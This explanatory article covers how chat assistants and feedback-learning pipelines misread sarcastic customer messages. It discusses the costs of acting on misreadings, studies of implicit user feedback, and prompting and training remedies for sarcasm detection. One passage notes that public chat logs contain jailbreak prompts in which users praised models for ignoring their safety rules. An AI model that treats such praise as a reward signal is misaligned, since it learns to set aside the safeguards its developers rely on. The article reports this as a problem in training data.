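The cost of a mistake depends on whether the assistant can undo the action. A wrong "You're welcome!" costs a sentence. A wrong cancellation could delete the order history that the customer needs to prove that the kettle arrived broken. Suppose that checking first costs a customer who meant it 1 unit of annoyance, and that wrongly canceling an account costs 50. If p is the probability that the customer meant it, acting at once is better only when

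p × 1 > (1 − p) × 50

which works out to p above 98 percent. For an action that the shop can reverse at a cost of 2, the threshold falls to 67 percent. The same reading of the same sentence can therefore be good enough for one action and far too uncertain for another.

An assistant can also mistake a sincere message for sarcasm. If a customer asks to cancel and the assistant treats the request as a joke, apologizes and offers a discount, the account stays open and the shop keeps charging for it. To the customer, it looks like the company is making it hard to cancel.

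### Joke posts as advice

A well-known case of a system taking jokes at face value comes from web search. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from web pages, to all its users in the United States. Within days, people were sharing strange ones, including advice to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained in a company blog post at the end of that month that some answers had used sarcastic or trolling posts from discussion forums, and she gave the glue answer as an example. There was little serious writing on how many rocks a person should eat, so the system used a satirical article that a geology software company had republished on its website. Reid listed misread nuances of language on the web among the usual causes of bad answers. Google then limited satire and humor in AI Overviews and restricted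 the use of posts by the public where they could give misleading advice.

The people who wrote those jokes were writing for other forum users, who would have had the surrounding thread to help them understand. Google's system presented the text as an answer without that context. Google's fix was largely to change which pages the system could use, which is easier than teaching it to recognize every joke.

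A support assistant runs a similar risk if it looks up answers in a company's customer forum or old chats. A forum post about a kettle that keeps switching off might say, "Just hit it with a hammer, worked for me!" The assistant could repeat this to a customer as a repair tip, even though nobody in their conversation was being sarcastic. The company would have to watch for sarcasm in these sources as well as in customers' messages.

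### Evidence from customer service

There is little direct evidence that sarcasm misleads software in customer service. In *Using Structured Representation and Data*, an IBM Research study, Misra, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2019) collected tweets from companies' customer service pages and had five people rate the sentiment of each one. That left 17,779 tweets, 64 percent of them negative. The researchers then trained several programs to label tweets as positive or negative. They checked by hand tweets that one of the simpler programs had wrongly labeled positive and found that some were sarcastic.

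In two published examples, the program missed the complaint in a tweet. One tweet begins "Love u" and then recommends that the company hide a broken button in its app. The other says that its writer will miss a vote because of a late train, and ends with "Awesome".

Misra and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were sarcastic, and even the total number of errors is uncertain. Their test set had 2,244 negative tweets. The simplest program marked about 700 of these as positive if we calculate from the reported precision for positive tweets, but about 300 if we calculate from the reported recall for negative tweets, so the two figures can't both be right. They also cite earlier work on opinions posted online, in which about 35 percent of a program's errors came from failing to account for irony, but that percentage may not hold for customer service.

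The programs were also far simpler than a language model. The one examined counted words from lists of positive and negative terms, so "Love" and "Awesome" made it more likely to read a message as praise. The researchers' best program got the second example right without detecting sarcasm. It replaced "able" in "not able" with "incapable", which made the sentence negative enough to outweigh "Awesome". This would not help with "Great, that was really helpful", which has no negated word to replace.

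Readers supplied the study's correct labels, so it could miss sarcasm that they failed to recognize. If a customer's thanks were sarcastic and the readers took them as sincere, a program that did the same would have been marked correct. Public tweets also differ from private chats, since a customer may be performing for other readers as well as complaining to the company.

### How people vent at chatbots

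People get angry with chatbots, and much of that anger follows the chatbot's mistakes. Searchable, an analytics company, studied messages that people in the United States sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, says the study covered 8 million messages. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes Searchable's figures that one in three users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

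The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52 percent of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood a request. Another 8 percent followed a refusal or a lecture. A customer who turns hostile after getting the same menu three times belongs to the first group.

By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31 percent of complaints with swearing and left 35 percent unfixed, compared with 41 percent resolved and 24 percent unfixed for calm complaints. (葉 gives 24 and 35 percent as the shares resolved, which seems to be a mix-up with the unfixed shares.) The swearing may not have caused the worse results. People probably swear more when a problem is hard or when the chatbot has already failed several times, and those problems would also be harder to fix for a polite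 user.

The study counted derogatory words, so it can't show how common sarcasm is. "Great, that was really helpful" contains none and would pass as polite. The chats were also with general chatbots, and people may behave differently towards a shop that owes them money. The study does suggest that repeated failures are a good point to check for anger, including anger without swear words.

An angry customer may still give sincere thanks later in the conversation. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a customer service software company, which found that people are often both rude and kind to a chatbot in the same conversation, and that cursing doesn't stop them from saying thank you. A customer may swear at the second menu, get the refund on the fourth attempt and then sincerely thank the assistant. An assistant that treats every thank-you after an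 angry message as sarcasm would respond to that customer's thanks with an apology.

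## Reading satisfaction from users' replies

Few customers would rate a shop's chat assistant, even if the shop asked all of them to. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites research in which 1 to 3 percent of users gave ratings such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and other research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can make people less satisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations and rated an answer in 2 percent of them. About 67 percent of the conversations had more than one user message, and in all of these the researchers could look for signs of satisfaction in what users wrote.

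Researchers call this second kind of evidence implicit feedback because it comes from what users write or do next rather than from a rating. Companies have strong reasons to use it. Microsoft says Bing and its Copilot assistant keep improving by learning from people's interactions.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted explicit and implicit feedback in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese assistant in *UXBench*. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times and complained in words 199 times, but they repeated requests 10,337 times and rephrased requests 4,773 times. The refund customer, who asked three times before writing "Great, that was really helpful", would have counted among the repeats even if nobody noticed the sarcasm. But implicit feedback requires another message, and many unhappy users don't send one. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83 percent of conversations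 ended right after the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

### Checking each message against a list

An early method used a sentiment model, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot, and the human messages around them. One version of the method counted a chatbot message as good if the person's next message was positive and at least five words long. They set the minimum length because the sentiment model struggled with very short messages. "Great, that was really helpful" has five words, so the third menu would probably have counted as a good answer.

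Newer methods give a language model a list of signs to look for. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from earlier work in which GPT-4 derived the signs from conversations that users had rated. GPT-4o reads a conversation and names every sign that applies to each user message. Software can then add up the labels for a report or turn them into training data.

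The table shows how six of the signs would apply to the refund chat.

| Sign | What it covers | The refund customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (satisfied) | Thanks or compliments for an answer | Matches the literal words |
| Praise (satisfied) | Positive words or emojis that show enthusiasm | Matches the literal words |
| Positive closure (satisfied) | A friendly ending with no further request | Matches if the customer then leaves |
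| Negative feedback (dissatisfied) | Open frustration, annoyance or anger | Doesn't match, because the anger isn't explicit |
| Ignored (dissatisfied) | A hint that the answer missed what the user wanted | Matches the intended meaning |
| Revision (dissatisfied) | A request to change the answer, or similar questions again and again | Matches the second and third requests |

The list therefore has a suitable label for the sarcastic message, but a model has to recognize the sarcasm to choose it. The instructions make that harder by telling the model to judge each turn "solely based on the turn's User utterance", although they also tell it to analyze the conversation. A model that followed the word "solely" literally would ignore the three menus, which are the best evidence of sarcasm. The prompt mentions sarcasm only in a long list of conversation topics.

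Thanks and praise made up about half of the signs of satisfaction that human annotators found using the same list.

Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human labels on 50 conversations with more than 500 messages. Its precision and recall for satisfaction were both about 73 percent. For dissatisfaction, its precision was 83 percent but its recall was only 48 percent, so GPT-4o missed about half of the messages that people had labeled as unhappy. As in the IBM study of customer tweets, the labels came from readers, so the comparison can't reveal sarcasm that the readers missed.

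Readers don't always agree on whether a user is satisfied. In the *WildFeedback* check, their Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of an OpenAI study, reports that the study's annotators had a kappa of only 0.13 when judging the quality of interactions, which is close to chance.

Some systems learn their own list of signs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, had GPT-4 propose signs such as "User expresses gratitude", and another model write examples of each, such as "I really appreciate your help". Their program measures how similar a real message is to these examples, and a simple classifier uses the similarities to choose between satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied. A sarcastic thank-you is very similar to a sincere one, so the program is unlikely to tell them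 apart.

In one of their examples, the assistant tells a user that the requested booking dates aren't available and offers to check others. The user declines and says "Thank you". The program classes this as satisfaction, giving the most weight to the "Thank you". The user may only have been polite, since the conversation seems to have ended without a booking.

The researchers tested the program on three sets of conversations about bookings, recommendations and similar tasks, which are closer to customer service than general chats are. The program classified 60 to 66 percent of messages correctly, compared with 46 to 54 percent for GPT-4 when given three examples. A program that always answered "satisfied" would have scored roughly 40 to 50 percent.

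### Sarcasm among a thousand positive replies

A company could run a second model over positive-looking replies to find the sarcastic ones. Suppose it has 1,000 such replies, and the model catches 60 percent of the sarcastic ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sincere ones. The share of flagged replies that are actually sarcastic depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all 1,000 replies that are sarcastic.

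| | If 10% are sarcastic | If 2% are sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic replies | 100 | 20 |
| Sarcastic replies flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Sincere replies flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged replies | 105 | 61 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 20% |
| Replies still counted as praise | 895 | 939 |
| Complaints among those | 40 (4.5%) | 8 (0.9%) |

When sarcasm is rarer, the flags become less reliable and the remaining praise becomes more reliable. At 2 percent, four out of five flagged replies would come from happy customers, but the remaining praise would contain less than half as many complaints as before.

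The number of flags is also a poor measure of how much sarcasm there is. In the table, five times as much sarcasm produces only 1.7 times as many flags, because most of the flags at the lower rate are false alarms. A company that knows the model's error rates can correct for this:

share of sarcastic replies = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05)

For 61 flags in 1,000 replies, this correction gives (0.061 − 0.05) ÷ 0.55, or 2 percent. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the model flagged 6 percent of sincere praise instead of the assumed 5 percent, the company would see about 71 flags and estimate 3.8 percent, nearly double the true 2 percent.

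Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of sarcasm in messages to assistants, so it's hard to say which column is more realistic. The usual estimate of 8 to 12 percent comes from online debates and conversations among friends. Sarcasm isn't among the six kinds of negative feedback that Hong and colleagues counted or the 18 signs in *WildFeedback*, so any sarcastic messages in those studies are mixed in with other categories.

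A sarcasm rate for all messages would not be enough anyway, because the calculation needs the rate among positive-looking replies, and those are rare. With Shi and colleagues' list, 8,186 of about 628,000 messages were labeled as showing satisfaction, or 13 in every 1,000. If one message in 1,000 were sarcastic praise that the model had taken literally, such messages would account for about 8 percent of the satisfaction labels.

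### Praise for the worst answers

People are sarcastic about bad answers, so a program that misses sarcasm records praise for bad answers. This biases any comparison between two versions of an assistant. Random labeling errors would make the comparison noisier, but with enough chats the better version would still come out ahead.

In this example with invented numbers, a shop tests two versions of its assistant on 1,000 chats each and compares how many customers say thank you. As in the earlier calculation, 40 of every 100 customers who get help thank the assistant sincerely. When version A can't help, it says so, and only 5 of every 100 of those customers reply with sarcastic thanks. Version B shows the same menu again, which provokes sarcastic thanks from 20 of every 100.

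| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who got help | 900 | 850 |
| Customers who didn't | 100 | 150 |
| Sincere thanks | 360 | 340 |
| Sarcastic thanks | 5 | 30 |
| Thanks in the report | 365 | 370 |

Version B fails 50 percent more customers and gets more recorded thanks. The shop might release it to everyone.

Even the imperfect detector from the previous table would correct this. After it removed 60 percent of the sarcastic thanks and 5 percent of the sincere ones, Version A would have 344 thanks left and Version B 335. But the example depends on one version provoking much more sarcasm than the other. If both provoked it from 5 of every 100 customers they failed, Version A would lead by 365 to about 348 without any detector.

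Misread sarcasm can also distort satisfaction trends. If an assistant breaks down for a week and customers become sarcastic, the satisfaction dashboard will show a smaller drop than there really was, in a week when managers rely on it most.

A model is most likely to mistake sincere thanks for sarcasm when they follow a long delay or several complaints, as in the late refund. An assistant or support agent who takes over difficult cases and solves them could therefore have more sincere thanks misread than one who handles easy questions.

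A model that judged both the answer and the user's thanks might avoid some of these mistakes, but current models tend to overrate answers. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 2,000 conversations and asked them to predict, without seeing the user's next message, whether the user had liked the last answer. Half of the users were dissatisfied. Every model was more accurate for satisfied users than for dissatisfied ones. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89 percent of the satisfied users and 62 percent of the dissatisfied ones. DeepSeek V3 identified almost all of the satisfied users but only 12 percent of the dissatisfied ones.

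The researchers suggest that models miss the problems behind much of this dissatisfaction, such as wordy or insensitive answers, more easily than factual errors. A model that has rated an answer as good is more likely to take a sarcastic thank-you literally.

### Dissatisfaction that users don't express

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tohoku University in Japan, suggests that even a perfect sarcasm detector would miss most unhappy users. The study used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the messages people wrote immediately after those answers, which made up 147 of the 824 user messages (17.8 percent). The labels come from the users themselves, so they include dissatisfaction that an outside reader might never notice.

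The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. A detector scores each message for how likely the user is to be dissatisfied and flags those above a threshold. A strict threshold usually gives high precision and low recall. Lowering it raises recall but usually lowers precision. The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate, here 17.8.

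| What the detector saw | GPT-5.1, no examples | BERT-small, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's message | 25.9 | 33.1 |
| Only the answer before it | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| The answer and the user's message | 19.9 | 33.0 |
| The user's previous message and this one | 23.7 | 33.2 |

GPT-5.1 was only about eight points better than guessing when it saw the user's message alone. When it also saw the answer the user was reacting to, its score fell to 19.9, barely above chance. Adding two examples to the prompt made little difference. BERT-small, a much smaller model, did better after training on a few hundred labeled messages. Its scores were still low, and seeing the user's message along with the answer raised them only about a point over seeing the answer alone.

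In one of the researchers' examples, the extra context misled GPT-5.1. ChatGPT had explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 took the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user was not dissatisfied. A longer log therefore doesn't always help. The task here wasn't detecting sarcasm, though, and a model does need to see the menus to recognize that "really helpful" is sarcastic.

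In most of the published examples of dissatisfaction, the user doesn't say they are unhappy. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". A third asked whether there was another way to delete a program. None of these users was being sarcastic. A customer who politely asks for a refund a second time would belong in the same group.

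Some of these messages are easier to recognize next to the user's previous one. The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which looks for messages unlike the rest. One such method's score rose from 20.0 to 32.8 when it could compare each message with the one before. The messages that benefited most were short, about 10 words on average, and differed in style from the previous message. The method gained little from the comparison in Polish or Japanese. For example, it missed a Polish user sending nearly the same request twice, which a human reader would clearly see as a sign of trouble.

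The study is small, with about 44 dissatisfied messages in each test. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have helped the trained network. This measure may also put GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage if its scores were less finely graded than the network's. The messages came from general chats with ChatGPT, and customers in support chats may be quicker to complain. Still, a company that treats every message without a complaint as a sign of satisfaction probably overestimates how happy its customers are, whether or not they use sarcasm.

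### Is the feedback good enough to learn from?

Companies also want to train assistants on users' replies, and researchers disagree about how well that works. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare language models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and positive feedback was rare.

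They call this feedback noisy for several reasons. One is that it is hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every message in these conversations, it found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback.

Users also praised answers that a company would not want to encourage. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality on average than randomly chosen ones. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the users praised the model for complying. The praise was sincere, but it would be a bad guide for training. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best on average, so the problem depends on who is using the assistant and why.

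Using complaints to improve answers also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the original request alone and once with the complaint as well. A scoring model rated the version written with the complaint higher only 48 percent of the time, even when it was given the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models on each set of rewritten answers. Models trained on the answers written with the complaint usually scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, but lower in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are clearly worded, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

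Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the judging is at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaints. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53 percent with the complaint and 26 percent without.

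Yet when another model compared the two revisions, it tended to prefer the ones written without the complaint. In cases where the complaint had made the difference between a fixed and an unfixed answer, this judge chose the fixed answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54 percent for the smaller model's. If that is right, earlier studies that relied on such judges, including the one by Liu and colleagues, may have underestimated how much feedback helps.

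In the real chats, a language model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its judgments agreed poorly with a human check (kappa = 0.24), which weakens that evidence. Agreement was much better (kappa = 0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. Feedback also helped in that experiment, so the main claim doesn't depend on the real chats alone.

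The disagreement is less about sarcasm than it might seem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed positive feedback and complaints that reflected only one user's taste. They defend using messages that point out a problem with an answer, and the most useful of these also say how to fix it. "Great, that was really helpful" does neither, even when a model recognizes it as a complaint. The useful information is in the customer's earlier messages, which asked for a refund.

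### What wrong labels do in training

The kind of damage missed sarcasm does depends on how a company uses the labels. The direct approach is to reward the answers that users praised. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a chatbot's message would get a positive reply. For each message, the chatbot then wrote 20 candidates and sent the one with the highest predicted score. If the shop did this with sarcastic replies labeled as positive, it would train the classifier to favor menus that customers hate.

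Liu and colleagues tested another direct method, which encourages answers that got positive feedback and discourages those that got negative feedback. One model's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback, while a weaker model improved or stayed about the same. They didn't check whether sarcasm affected these results.

*WildFeedback* is less vulnerable to missed sarcasm. It uses the answer before a dissatisfied message as a bad example, and GPT-4 writes a better one, guided by a summary of what the user seemed to want. If a sarcastic complaint were missed, the company would therefore usually lose a useful bad example rather than add a false good one. The first two menus might still get into the training data, because the customer's repeated requests match the "revision" sign.

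This approach improved models. Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft, won 32.4 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, up from 15.4 percent. Most of the gain probably came from GPT-4's better answers, not the users' feedback. When Shi and colleagues trained the same model on GPT-4 answers chosen without any user feedback, it reached 30.5 percent. If the feedback adds only about two points, errors in reading it can't do much harm here, but they would do more harm at a company that relied on its users' replies alone.

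Training on positive replies can also have good side effects. Pang and colleagues found that favoring messages that would make people joyful cut the share of controversial messages from 17 to 8.5 percent. Favoring messages that kept people talking raised that share to 24.5 percent, possibly because provoked users write back. The researchers suggest releasing the improved chatbot and collecting new feedback to correct any side effects. That would work less well for sarcasm, since a chatbot that had learned to repeat useless answers would receive more sarcastic thanks, and the next round of training would reward those answers again.

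Nobody appears to have measured how much sarcasm it takes to harm a model in training. But the earlier table suggests that a company using a sarcasm detector on training data should drop the flagged replies rather than relabel them. At a base rate of 2 percent, the detector flags 49 sincere replies and 12 sarcastic ones. If the company drops all 61, it loses 5 percent of its good examples. If it relabels them as complaints, it trains its assistant to avoid 49 answers that customers liked along with 12 they disliked.

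## What reduces the errors

A remedy that catches more sarcasm may also cause a model to misread more sincere thanks as sarcasm, so a shop needs to know how each remedy affects both kinds of error. Most studies report only a combined score such as accuracy or F1. In a few cases, readers can calculate the two error rates from the published figures with simple arithmetic.

### Better prompts

The prompt is the cheapest thing to change. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, started from the view that people take in sarcasm all at once, from many cues, instead of reasoning their way to it. They tested four methods, which they call SarcasmCue:

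- Chain of contradiction: the model names the surface sentiment, works out the true intention, and calls the text sarcastic if the two don't match.
- Graph of cues: the model picks cues such as punctuation, topic or emotional contrast one at a time, from a list of ten, until it is 95 percent confident.
- Bagging of cues: the model judges the text several times, each time from a random handful of the cues, and the majority wins.
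- Tensor of cues: extra layers, trained on labeled examples, combine the model's internal representations of linguistic, contextual and emotional cues.

Of the four methods, only chain of contradiction and graph of cues work in steps. The table gives macro F1 averaged over four datasets: two of debate forum posts, one of tweets and one of sitcom lines.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
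|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 67.8 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| General step-by-step prompt | 55.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Graph of cues | 67.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Bagging of cues | 66.8 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.9 |
| Tensor of cues | | | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Chain of contradiction gained 3.0 points on GPT-4o, 1.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nothing on the two small models. Tensor of cues did far better on the small models, but unlike the other methods, it had learned from labeled examples. Its lead is therefore weak evidence on whether detecting sarcasm is a step-by-step process. Yao and colleagues concede that their results give no clear evidence on that question, and the best method on both large models worked in steps.

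The three methods that need no training produced more false alarms than missed cases of sarcasm. Chain of contradiction probably did so because its last step treats any mismatch between words and intention as a likely sign of sarcasm, and polite white lies have that mismatch too.

The gains also did not reappear on a newer model. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* reports that the same three prompts averaged between 70.2 and 72.2 percent accuracy on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 73.1 percent for a plain question.

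*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses two calls to the model. In the first call, the model summarizes the conversation, repeats the remark and answers six questions about it, including what the speaker implies, what the speaker takes for granted, and whether there is any pretense. In the second call, it reviews that analysis and decides whether the remark is sarcastic.

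GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.0 to 86.7 percent on tweets and from 67.2 to 79.4 percent on sitcom lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about six points on the tweets but lost two on the sitcom lines. Lee and colleagues took the baseline figures from the SarcasmCue paper instead of running the plain prompt themselves, so differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gain. They don't report false alarms separately.

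A company using a current model may gain little from this method. The tweets come from the same collection as TweetEval's irony task, on which the 2026 models that Arslan tested already had F1 scores of 82 to 91 with a plain instruction.

Background information may help more than extra reasoning. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites an extension of this prompting method that improved macro F1 by up to 9.87 percent by looking up relevant material and adding it to the prompt. *The Register Gap* also notes that in Nigerian discussions, switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, so a fixed list of cues will suit some customers better than others.

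Labeled examples in the prompt are another option. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SarcasmBench found they worked better than either a plain question or examples combined with step-by-step reasoning. One example may be too few, since in tests by Yao and colleagues, chain of contradiction did slightly worse with one example and better with five or ten.

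### Putting a theory of conversation in the prompt

Prompts have helped more clearly when the model also reads an account of what happened. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested prompts that gave models the PragMega stories with a short summary of a theory and told them to reason by it. One summary covered Grice's maxims, and the other covered relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's account of how listeners look for the reading most worth the effort of working it out.

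The table gives the percentage of irony questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice summary | Relevance theory summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 66 | 73 | 71 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 56 | 72 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 44 | 55 | 51 |

The Grice summary beat both ordinary prompts on every model. To check whether any academic-sounding instruction would work as well, Sato and colleagues also told the models to follow irrelevant theories, such as graph theory, and invented ones. According to one invented theory, listeners should take anything said from within 50 centimeters as a command. Over all five kinds of language in the test, no control prompt did better than the two real summaries. But GPT-4o scored 90.0 percent when told only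 the name of the invented distance theory and 90.2 percent when told only to follow Gricean theory. The explanation of a theory therefore seems to matter much more than its name.

These gains are less certain than they look. The 125 irony questions are probably PragMega's 25 irony stories with the answer options in five different orders. If so, the six-point gap between step-by-step reasoning and the Grice summary on GPT-4o comes from one or two stories. All of the stories end in an ironic remark, so the test can't show whether the summaries would make a model misread sincere thanks as sarcasm. The Grice summary describes how listeners find hidden meanings, which hints that there may be one. Cao and colleagues' theory-of-mind prompts, which reduced literal errors on PILAPS, gave a similar hint. The paired chats suggested earlier would show whether such hints cause false alarms.

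### Scoring the parts separately

The system in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* replaces the single question with several smaller ones. One call to the model scores how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. Another imagines a likely situation in which someone would write them, and a third scores how people would normally feel about that situation, on the same scale. The system then computes the discrepancy:

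D = M − E

Here M is the score for the literal words and E is the score for the expected feeling. Another call rates from 0 to 1 how well the message fits a sarcastic intention. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to labeled examples, then combines the size of D, the intention score and whether M and E have opposite signs into a probability of sarcasm.

In one case, a forum user apologizes for butting into a discussion and explains that another user has misunderstood evolutionary theory. The apologetic tone gave M = 0.10. The system judged that correcting a misunderstanding is good, which gave E = 0.60, so D was −0.50. Despite this sizable gap, both scores were positive and the intention score was only 0.10, and the system correctly classed the message as sincere. Removing the intention score reduced the system's accuracy more than removing any other part, so the gap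 alone is a poor guide to sarcasm.

In the refund chat, "Great, that was really helpful" might get M = 0.8. Because the system doesn't read the chat log, it would probably infer that the problem was solved, set E at 0.8 as well, and find no discrepancy. If its input included the three menus, E might be −0.7 and the discrepancy D would be 1.5. The researchers tested only single texts and list conversation history as future work.

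With GPT-4.1-mini, the system averaged 75.0 percent accuracy, compared with 73.1 percent for a plain question. Part of that small gain may come from fitting the formula and its cut-off to labeled examples, which the plain question didn't have. The paper doesn't report false alarms separately, but accuracy and macro F1 were almost identical, which suggests that neither kind of error dominated. Each message took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.9, which is acceptable for a monthly report but slow for a live chat.

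### Training on many kinds of implied meaning

*PragReST* improves a model with practice questions that the model writes for itself. In the run with Qwen3-14B, the steps were:

1. The model wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about an implied meaning and an answer. It then graded them, and the researchers kept the better half.
2. The model answered the remaining questions with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said. The suggested pattern begins "If the speaker had intended X, they would likely have said Y."
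3. The researchers kept the answers that the model judged correct and trained the model to produce them without those instructions.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training rewarded those that the original model judged correct.

Averaged over three tests of implied meaning, the training raised accuracy by 5.4 points on Qwen3-8B and 5.5 points on Qwen3-14B. Two models from other developers gained 5.3 and 6.7 points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. On PragMega, the training removed about half of the literal readings, but it did not reduce errors in which the model read more into a story than the text supported. False alarms are errors of that kind, so the training may do little to prevent apologies to happy customers.

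### Training a sarcasm detector

A company can also train a model for sarcasm alone. This is the remedy with the best evidence of reducing false alarms.

*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) tested models on Reddit comments about politics, half of them sarcastic according to the writers' own "/s" tags. A version of GPT-4 with no special training reached 70 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.75. Llama-2-13b, after training on more than 10,000 labeled comments, reached 83.5 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.834. In an earlier study of the same collection, five people averaged 83 percent accuracy, and their majority vote was right 85 percent of the time.

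The 70 percent is the share of all comments that the model labeled correctly. Toronto Metropolitan University's article about this work, *Don't you get it?!* (2026), incorrectly describes it as the share of sarcastic comments that the model identified. Because half of the comments were sarcastic, accuracy and F1 together determine both error rates. The last two columns apply those rates to 1,000 messages, 100 of them sarcastic.

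| | Sarcastic comments caught | Sincere comments flagged | Messages flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untrained for the task | about 90% | about 50% | 540 | 17% |
| Llama-2-13b, trained | about 83% | about 16% | 226 | 37% |

The untrained model's main error was flagging half of the sincere comments as sarcastic. Training cut those false alarms by about two-thirds, though the trained model missed slightly more sarcasm. An untrained chat version of Llama-2-13b did even worse and, judging from its figures, called almost every comment sarcastic.

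*SarcasmReasoner* shows a similar pattern on video clips. Training raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's F1 on sarcastic sitcom lines from 62 to 75 and its F1 on sincere lines from 47 to 70.

A small model trained to detect sarcasm can also beat larger models that were not. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested sarcasm detection in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They trained DistilBERT, a compact network, on about 19,000 English news headlines and then on about 2,300 Hinglish ones. It classified 84 percent of the test headlines correctly. The best of four larger models without this training, Llama 3.1 with a few examples in the prompt, classified 62 percent correctly.

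That comparison favors the trained network. The sarcastic headlines all came from The Onion and the sincere ones from HuffPost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated them into Hinglish. DistilBERT could therefore learn each site's style, while the untrained models could not. A network that recognizes The Onion's style won't necessarily recognize a sarcastic customer. The small networks in Jang and Frassinelli's tests lost most of their ability when they moved to a different kind of text, so a shop would need to train the network on its own chats.

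Training also made the Toronto researchers' models worse at every other kind of request, so a shop couldn't use one as its whole chatbot. Miranskyy suggests running the detector alongside the main chatbot to warn it of sarcastic comments. The warning should probably also describe what the customer wants, since Yerukola and colleagues found that stating the speaker's real meaning improved replies more than saying that the speaker was ironic.

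Gole and Miranskyy also found that accuracy could rise or fall between releases of the same GPT model. A shop that relies on a commercial model should therefore repeat its sarcasm test after every update.

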